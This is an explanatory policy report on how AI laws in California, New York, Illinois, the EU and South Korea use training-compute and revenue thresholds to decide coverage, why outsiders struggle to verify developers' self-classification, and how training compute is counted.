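# Checking from outside whether an AI model or developer is covered by regulation

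## How AI laws decide which models and developers they cover

Since 2023, governments in the United States, Europe and Asia have written rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and the companies that build them. Each law contains a coverage test, which determines whether the law applies to a particular model or developer. Most coverage tests are thresholds, which compare a measured quantity with a fixed value. For example, California's frontier AI law covers a general-purpose model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

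A developer can usually work out whether a law covers it or its models, but outsiders often cannot, because the necessary numbers are in the developer's own records. How much outsiders can work out depends a good deal on which quantity lawmakers chose to measure, and most have chosen the amount of computation used in training.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

These laws apply to foundation models. California, New York and Illinois all define a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. European law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. Training compute alone does not determine coverage, so a specialised weather model could in principle pass 10^26 operations and still fall outside these laws.

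A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about the length of a short word. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. The next stage, post-training, includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens behaviour that scored well.

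A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per token for every active parameter, meaning every parameter the model uses to process that token. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is more than three times the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pause would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, so developers run many thousands of chips in parallel.

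### Why lawmakers chose training compute

What worries lawmakers is dangerous capability, and training compute is a proxy for it: a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing the law cares about. Other proxies were available. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor, sorted the candidates into four families and matched each with a precedent from older regulation:

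- Properties of the developer, such as headcount. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most ten employees from keeping injury logs.
- Costs of development, including training compute. Their precedent is the Clean Air Act, under which large polluting facilities need permits once emissions pass 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the type of facility.
- Properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. The comparison here is the limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories test for.
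- Impact after release, such as the number of users. The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra scrutiny on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Compute has practical advantages over most of these. Bommasani and colleagues note that there are fairly authoritative methods for counting it. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, since they have to budget for the chips anyway. Compute also used to track capability reasonably well. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that using compute made sense while training compute mainly determined what a model could do and a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations.

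Training compute now tracks a model's capabilities less closely than it did. Ansari describes developers getting more out of a finished model by letting it reason at greater length, sampling many answers, or embedding it in software that gives it tools and memory, none of which adds to its training compute. Ansari supposes that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that computes more at the time of use. These figures are hypothetical, but there is little doubt that computing more at the time of use can reduce the training a capability requires. Bommasani and colleagues add that models for different media use vastly different amounts of compute, that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given result, and that a compute figure does not indicate how widely people will use the model.

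Both sources would keep compute as a first filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Their objections still matter for verification, because an outsider who proves that a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train has shown only that the law applies, not that the model is dangerous.

### The tests now on the books

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy by requiring developers to report models above it to the federal government. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which included a training-cost threshold of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and commissioned the working group that produced the California report.

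Its successor, SB 53, is the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier models, meaning those at the leading edge of capability. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The California Department of Technology, which must review the law's definitions every year, reproduces them in full. They build on one another:

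- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.
- A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or has begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power.
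- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Under this wording, an intention is enough once training has begun, so a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, when the only evidence is its internal plan. The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that earned $450 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027 would not count as large until 1 January 2028.

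The revenue test also partly conflicts with the advice California commissioned. Bommasani and colleagues warned against generic tests of company size because small firms can build influential models (their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek) and because such tests can cover big companies that do little AI work. SB 53 mostly avoids the second problem by applying the revenue test only to developers already past the compute threshold. The first problem partly remains. A small company with a very large model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, but only large frontier developers must write and follow a safety framework.

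New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different test from California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. A large developer was one that had trained at least one such model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training them. Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the lack of "adequate specificity" and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue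 test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the distillation clause and otherwise follows California's three definitions almost word for word. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

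Illinois became the third state on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that, unlike the other two, requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the law uses the same two numbers.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the provider (the Act's word for the developer) then takes on the strictest duties. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate models on other grounds. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP and combines it with criteria about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives,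 safety and basic rights.

| Law | Applies from | Quantity | Value | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Training compute, later training included; for the heavier duties, also revenue with affiliates in the previous calendar year | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million | The developer |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | Cumulative training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | The provider, which must notify the Commission |
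| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | The developer; if large, it files a disclosure statement |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | The developer; if large, it files a disclosure statement |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Cumulative training compute, with criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is | At least 10^26 FLOP | The company that develops or supplies the system |

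The American thresholds may change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies the rules should cover among California's open design choices. However, changing the law's definitions would take a new statute. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general revise them by regulation, but under the final law the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

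### The developer classifies itself

In every row of the table, the developer makes the first decision, through self-classification. It adds up its own compute, looks at its own revenue, and concludes whether the law applies to it.

Of these laws, California's SB 53 gives outsiders the least information about which developers it covers. The Future of Privacy Forum groups the law's duties into four: a published safety framework, a transparency report for each new model, reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. None of these requires a developer to tell the state how much compute it used. A company that publishes no framework may be below the threshold, may have miscounted, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which.

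New York adds a register. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration was already open. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. The statute doesn't require it to include a compute total or a revenue figure, though the responsible office may require more information. Failing to file can cost a company $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid fees. By definition, a large frontier developer takes in more than $500 million a year. The register will therefore show which companies have accepted that they are large frontier developers,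 but it cannot identify those that should have filed and didn't.

The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* similarly does not help find developers that wrongly treat themselves as not covered, because only a company that already regards itself as covered will hire an auditor. Under the text that the state's Senate passed, a large frontier developer must retain an auditor from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the duties on frameworks and transparency.

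European law comes closest to an exception. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will, so the regulator at least receives a claim it can question. The Commission can also act without a notification. Even so, the process normally starts with a number that the provider calculated.

### Who the outsiders are

Outsiders differ widely in how much information they can get about a developer and its models. The public, which here includes researchers, journalists and rival companies, has only what developers publish or accidentally reveal and what anyone can learn by using a released model. Appointed auditors can see inside the company, on terms set by a contract or statute. Regulators can demand information and punish a refusal, to the extent that their statute gives them those powers.

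Under the Senate-passed Illinois text, an auditor could see evidence that the regulator does not. The text entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general may request the finished audit report, but with the company's permitted redactions.

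### Three properties of a threshold

The quantity being tested also affects whether any of these outsiders can check a coverage test. Bommasani and colleagues single out three properties on which quantities differ. California has since written close equivalents of all three, including external verifiability, into the yearly review of SB 53's definitions.

Determination time is when a quantity can first be known. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it can test for dangerous abilities only once it has a model, and count users only after release. This limits what a law can require. If a company learns only after release that it is covered, it is too late to regulate how it chose its training data.

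Measurability concerns how hard a quantity is to measure and whether there is an agreed way to measure it. Without an agreed method, two engineers can arrive at different compute totals for the same model, for example because only one of them counts the compute used to generate artificial training text.

The last criterion, external verifiability, is the extent to which parties other than the developer can establish whether the test is met. This criterion nearly reverses the ordering. Outsiders with access to a model can rerun a capability test and compare results, whereas the size of the training data may be impossible to observe from outside. Training compute falls somewhere between. Bommasani and colleagues count it as a strength that compute "may be externally verifiable", but they mean by those who operate or monitor the data centres where training happens. A cloud company that rents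 out 50,000 chips for four months can roughly estimate how much compute its customer could have used. A member of the public reading the release announcement has much less information, and if a developer owns its data centres, there is no outside cloud company that could supply an estimate.

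## Why coverage should be checkable by someone other than the developer

### From a policy report to a clause of law

California's interest in letting outsiders check coverage goes back to a short paragraph in section 5.1 of the policy report that Governor Newsom commissioned. Bommasani and colleagues warn there that a rule may not have the effect lawmakers wanted if a company alone decides whether the rule applies to it. They cite one case as evidence, a New York City law on hiring software.

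The report came out in June 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53. That September, *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoted the report's advice on thresholds, including the phrase "external verifiability", when discussing who would have to comply. The analysis presents the yearly review of the law's definitions mainly as a way to keep up with the technology and make developers' obligations clear to them.

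California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. Under clause (b)(5), the department must take into account "the external verifiability of determining whether a person or foundation model is covered", with the stated aim of "definitions that are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

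The two clauses before clause (b)(5) serve developers. Clause (b)(3) favours definitions that let a company know early whether the law will apply to it, and clause (b)(4) favours simple ones. Both add "if possible", but clause (b)(5) does not. This difference probably matters little, because the department only has to weigh these considerations and the legislature may ignore its advice. Clause (b)(5) does not specify which other parties must be able to verify coverage. It would arguably allow a definition that only an auditor with full access to the company's records could check.

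These aims can conflict. Training compute suits clause (b)(3) because a developer knows it early, while capability tests suit clause (b)(5) but cannot be run until the model is finished.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may not use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences in outcome by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website.

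Whether the law applies depends on how the employer uses the software. Under DCWP's rules, it applies if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose two employers rent the same program. One gives the score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision and no other factor more than 30%, so the law applies. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, and never lets the score overrule anything, so the law doesn't apply. Applicants see the same web form in both cases, so they can't tell from it whether the law applies.

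In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were obeying the law. They drew 391 employers at random from a list mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students looked for each employer's audit and notice as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings, and employers were emailed from Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, to ask whether the search had missed anything.

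The search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among the 391 employers. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time had published 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice.

This looks like mass disobedience, but Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude that from the counts. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may:

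- use no such software
- not know about the law
- have decided that its software falls outside the law
- still be looking for an auditor
- have commissioned an audit and kept the results back
- have notified applicants by email or post
- have put the documents somewhere hard to find

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which the public can't tell whether an employer is obeying the law or breaking it. Some employers in this situation are violating the law and others are complying with it.

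The same gap makes it impossible to calculate a compliance rate. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if the law applied to only 20 of the 391 employers, but 6% if it applied to 300. Publishing an audit doesn't prove that an employer is covered, because a cautious employer may publish one the law doesn't require. One employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software was not the kind the law regulates.

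Asking the employers did not help much. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. All 23 may have been right, but the researchers had no way to check.

Some employers appear to have held back bad results. The audits report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, professional auditors of these tools said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The interviews can't show how common this was, but they make it doubtful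 that the published audits are typical.

Journalist Hilke Schellmann told SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, that the law was "absolutely toothless" and blamed the discretion it leaves to employers. Her claim goes further than the study, which cannot show how many employers misused that discretion. The study also took place only about four months after the law took effect, when bias auditing was a new business. Its sample leaned towards employers of university graduates.

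The New York State Comptroller later audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP also relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

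Those 32 audits came from employers that had published something, so the comparison measures how well the city read documents it already had and leaves out employers that should have published but didn't. Still, an agency that missed most of the potential problems in published audits was unlikely to find those employers, and complaints were unlikely to reveal them either. A job seeker who does not know how an employer weighs a score has little basis for a complaint, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they wrote.

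Enforcement may have improved since then. DLA Piper reports that DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to use interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. Such checks could show how an employer uses a tool, which a search of its website cannot. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes DCWP as having a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a more aggressive approach to enforcement in general.

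The coverage test in New York's hiring law is much vaguer than a compute threshold. An employer can sometimes avoid coverage by describing its hiring process differently, while a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations is above California's threshold however the developer describes it. Wright and colleagues would remove much of the vagueness by applying the law to any system that turns an applicant's data into a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer does with the result. A precise threshold leaves less room for honest disagreement and for excuses. But New York's experience still matters for SB 53, because outsiders can't tell an exempt company from one that is breaking the law if only the developer knows how much compute it used.

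### How one wrong answer removes every duty

The argument for external verifiability runs in four steps:

1. SB 53 attaches its duties to a status. A company that is not a frontier developer has no documents to publish under the law, and it does not have to explain why.
2. A company above the threshold that classifies itself as below it also publishes nothing.
3. Outsiders see the same silence in both cases, so the silence gives them no particular reason to suspect either company.
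4. Every later duty depends on the status, so a company that gets the first answer wrong, by mistake or on purpose, escapes all of them at once.

The duties in the fourth step make up most of the law. Besides the safety framework and the transparency reports, the Assembly committee's analysis lists regular summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services about the risks from models a developer uses internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Some of these duties apply only to large frontier developers, so a company can avoid them by understating either its compute or its revenue.

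The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this ban probably would not cover a false compute figure. A company could argue that a count of computing operations is not a statement about risk, and that the ban does not apply to the company anyway because it is not a frontier developer.

Investigating every company that publishes no framework would waste a regulator's time. Suppose 50 AI companies publish no framework and two of them should have. Checking all 50 would mean 48 inquiries into companies that had done nothing wrong, and a regulator with time to check only five, chosen at random, would probably miss both violators. Even a rough outside estimate of compute would let the regulator start with the companies most likely to be covered.

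More thorough checks on companies that admit they are covered cannot make up for difficulty in establishing whether other companies are. To enforce a duty, the state has to establish that the law applies to a company and then that the company broke it. If the state has a 10% chance of establishing coverage and, once it has done so, a 90% chance of establishing the breach, its overall chance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. Perfect audits would raise the overall chance to only 10%, while doubling the chance of establishing coverage would raise it to 18%.

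### What a $1 million penalty can deter

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. If a company expects a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $100,000. A company that cared only about money would stay silent whenever silence saved it more than that. For a large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, $100,000 is less than 0.02% of revenue.

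The 10% is an assumption, and a real case might involve several violations. Suppose a large developer wrongly stays silent for a year in which it releases two frontier models. It would omit one framework, two transparency reports and, on the law's default schedule, four quarterly summaries of internal risks. If a court treated each missing document as a separate violation and imposed the maximum every time, the total would be $7 million and the expected penalty would be $700,000. If compliance would have cost $2 million, silence would still be cheaper unless the chance of detection rose above about 29%.

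The expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the chance of having to pay it, so lawmakers can increase it by raising either. Lawmakers weakened both while drafting SB 53. According to the committee's analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. At a 10% chance of detection, the original $10 million maximum would have given an expected penalty of $1 million. The current maximum would match that only if detection were certain. Making coverage easier to check can therefore partly substitute for a larger fine, without punishing honest mistakes more harshly.

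The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a transparency report, but it faces no penalty under that section if it doesn't. The revenue test is therefore worth checking too, because a large developer that passed as a small one would escape both the fines and the heavier duties.

Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for New York employers at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days). An employer with a bad audit might reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than that penalty, and publishing the audit would give plaintiffs evidence. Developers may have a similar reason not to publish a framework if it would give critics or a court a standard to hold them to.

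### Objections

Companies consider more than expected fines when deciding whether to obey the law, and several factors besides a formal check might keep them honest.

Few companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and anyone who follows the industry could name most of the likely ones, so checking whether these companies are frontier developers adds little. The Assembly committee's analysis, for example, calls Anthropic a frontier model developer and lists it among SB 53's supporters, so Anthropic could hardly claim that the law doesn't apply to it. But outsiders may still not know which of a company's models the law covers. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, and a leading developer may also release models trained with less compute. If the developer releases a model without a report, outsiders can't tell whether it owed one.

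The objection is much weaker for companies that are not yet famous. The next company to become famous may be small, as DeepSeek was, and Bommasani and colleagues note that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are fairly small by some conventional measures, such as headcount. A list of known leaders always lags behind new arrivals. It may also miss a company that is still training its first very large model, or that trains one only for its own use, because there is no launch to attract attention.

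Employees can reveal what a company hides. In 2024 several current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A large, well-known laboratory would find it hard to hide a false compute total from everyone who worked on the training run, but at a small company only a few people might know the figure. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may not be the engineers who plan training runs, and late amendments removed contractors from it. It also applies only to frontier developers, so employees of a company that denies being one couldn't be sure they were protected. California's general whistleblower law gives some protection to employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, but it would probably do little for an engineer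 working abroad for a foreign developer.

A company that sells to banks and governments, or is about to raise money from the public, has a lot to lose if people find out that it dodged a safety law. But a 10% chance of detection weakens this threat to its reputation just as it weakens the threat of a fine. Concern for reputation can also lead companies to disclose less. Wright and colleagues describe one employer whose audit showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups and who took the report down before the study began. The employer did not answer when they asked why, and it may simply have stopped using the software in New York. A secretive developer with few customers, or one whose customers are mostly in another country, may have little reputation to lose in California.

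Some companies will comply whether or not they have to. Wright and colleagues list the usual reasons: caution about an unclear law, a wish to look better than competitors, and auditors looking for business. AI developers already often publish documents called model cards when they release a model, although the Assembly committee's analysis notes that these vary widely in detail. Voluntary publication is useful to the public and makes external verifiability less urgent for the companies that do it, but it doesn't help a regulator find the companies that don't, which are the ones it would most want to find. Even a legal duty to report does not guarantee reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that few people file the reports of adverse vaccine reactions that the law requires.

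The last objection is that checking burdens developers. A compute total is commercially sensitive because a rival who knows it can judge how much a developer spent and how efficiently it trained the model. Bommasani and colleagues reply that developers lose little by publishing what competitors already know, and risk little by giving more sensitive information to the government if the government keeps it secure. They also argue that the AI industry can still become more open without giving up trade secrets. Developers have to estimate their compute for budgeting anyway, so reporting it takes little extra work.

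These replies work best for a coverage test, which needs much less information than a full account of how a company trained its model. To show that SB 53 applies, a developer only has to say that a model took more than 10^26 operations, and can keep the exact total, the number of parameters and the training data secret. Such a statement from a well-known laboratory would rarely surprise a competitor. A start-up in the middle of its first very large training run has a better case for secrecy, because rivals could learn what it was attempting just from its confirmation that it had crossed the threshold. That is a good reason to let it answer to a regulator in confidence, but not to let it alone decide whether the law applies.

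## What counts towards a training compute total

Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on pretraining a model, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, and 2.5 × 10^25 on running an older model to write text for the new one to learn from (synthetic data). Without the operations spent on synthetic data, the total is 9 × 10^25 and California's SB 53 does not cover the model. Including them raises the total to 1.15 × 10^26, and the law applies.

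Nobody can check a compute figure until someone has defined what it includes. Without that definition, the developer could know all three numbers exactly and still not know which total to report, and an auditor with full access to the records could not call either total false.

SB 53's definition, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, lists the original training run and the developer's later modifications, but not synthetic data. A developer could argue that generating synthetic data is not training, and a regulator could reply that the total "shall include" the listed stages, which leaves room for others. The definition also gives no formula or margin of error.

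### Three fuller sets of rules

The most detailed official rules are in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on which general-purpose models the EU AI Act covers, issued in July 2025 with an annex on estimating training compute. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a provider working out whether its model passes the systemic-risk threshold should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

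In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 text. The Commission's AI Office has also answered frequently asked questions about compute thresholds and modified models, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

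The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, proposes its own rules in its *Issue Brief*. A third set of rules comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) by Erben, Negele and colleagues, outside experts who advised the Commission's research service. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

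| Item | SB 53 | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-bit operation | One operation, on a plain reading | One operation | One operation | One operation |
| Text the model writes during reinforcement learning | Probably counts | Counts under the general rule | No rule | Counts |
| Synthetic data | No rule | Counts unless publicly accessible | No rule | Does not count if other models could reuse it |
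| Training a teacher model for distillation | No rule | Does not count | No rule | Does not count if the teacher is fixed |
| Abandoned experiments | No rule | Do not count | Do not count | Do not count |
| Tolerance | None stated | Error of up to 30% | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Minor techniques may go untracked, up to 20% of the total |

### Two ways to do the sum

The European Commission describes two methods and lets the provider choose either, or another of its own. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

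C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran, in seconds, H each chip's maximum speed in operations per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that maximum the run achieved. For example, 17,500 chips, each with a maximum speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 6 × 10^25 operations.

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the model during training by the operations in each pass. For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, this reduces to the rule of thumb compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^25 operations. Outsiders can use the same formulas, with estimates in place of the developer's records.

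The provider must report a figure that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A provider that reports 9 × 10^25 could therefore comply even if the true total were anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers may have to estimate before training ends, and it expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

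The two methods can give estimates that differ by more than 30%. Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates made both ways and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both figures and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures' product. If one method gave 9 × 10^25 and the other 1.26 × 10^26, the geometric mean would be about 1.06 × 10^26, just over California's threshold. Their annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which here gives 1.05 × 10^26.

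Recomputation is one possible source of disagreement. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude these repeated operations because they don't add to the model's capabilities. The forward pass takes about two of the six operations per parameter per token, so repeating all of it would raise the chips' work from 6 × 10^25 operations to 8 × 10^25. A developer that calculates its total from utilisation measured on the chips has to subtract the repeated operations.

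### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less exact, but according to Erben and colleagues, halving the bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform each second. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 8 bits therefore takes about as much chip time as 6 × 10^25 in 16 bits. If an 8-bit operation counted as half an operation, the 8-bit run would fall below California's threshold.

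All three sets of rules count an operation as one, whatever its precision. SB 53 seems to do the same, since it counts "integer or floating-point operations" and gives none of them a lower weight. Erben and colleagues defend equal counting on the ground that a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations. Someone estimating the total from which chips ran and for how long still needs to know the precision. If they assume 16 bits and the developer used 8, their estimate will be wrong by a factor of two.

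The rule is harder to apply to models whose parameters take up about one bit each, because these designs replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues would count the operations actually performed, and estimate that the six in the formula could fall as low as 0.16. With that figure, the total for a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would drop from 3.6 × 10^25 operations to about 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold. But they reached 0.16 by comparing the energy the operations use, whereas the laws count operations. Additions are operations too, so removing the multiplications and keeping the additions would only roughly halve the total.

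### Text that a model writes in order to learn

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts at a task can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

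Erben and colleagues would count the self-play, because the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model. SB 53 counts computing for "reinforcement learning", which most naturally covers both steps, but a developer might try a narrower reading. If 2 × 10^25 of the hypothetical model's reinforcement learning compute went into writing attempts, excluding it would reduce the total to 9.5 × 10^25, even with the synthetic data included.

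This question matters more as reinforcement learning grows. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with Google DeepMind staff, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. By the time the paper was written, compute for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. The paper also criticises current rules for missing reward models, which are separate models that score the main model's attempts. Training them can take substantial compute and strongly affects what the main model learns, but the Commission excludes that compute from the total.

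Synthetic data causes the sharpest disagreement. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including compute for samples the developer threw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because it needed all of them to find the ten. If the developer of the hypothetical model kept a tenth of its synthetic text and counted only that tenth, it would report 2.5 × 10^24 for synthetic data, and the total would be 9.25 × 10^25, again below California's threshold.

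Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse. They compare this data to text written by people, whose production nobody counts, and note that it is hard to tell which parts of a data set a model wrote. They also don't want the rules to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. These points are reasonable, but as they acknowledge, the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so the Commission had little room to agree.

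The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be indistinguishable from other public text. This creates an odd incentive to publish such data. Under a rule like the Commission's, the hypothetical developer could bring its total down from 1.15 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model. But rivals could then train on the data, which would deter many developers from publishing it.

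The hypothetical developer uses an unusually large amount of compute to generate synthetic data, about 42% as much as it uses for pretraining. Epoch AI puts the figure for Microsoft's phi-4 at about 25% and calls even that relatively extreme. At phi-4's share, synthetic data would still add 1.5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26.

Ansari observes that the existing thresholds exclude the compute a finished model uses to serve its users, so generating the same text could count towards the total when a developer does it for training but not when a customer asks for it.

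### Distillation from a larger model

Distillation uses compute to train a large teacher model, run it to produce outputs, and train a smaller student model on those outputs. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training from the student's total, but its rule on synthetic data counts the compute used to run the teacher to write private training text. For a teacher that no longer changes, Erben and colleagues similarly count only the compute used to run it.

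A total that leaves out the teacher model's training compute can miss by far the largest part. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. At the same ratio, the student of a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need 6 × 10^24, below both the Californian and the European thresholds. DistilBERT is small and old, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models.

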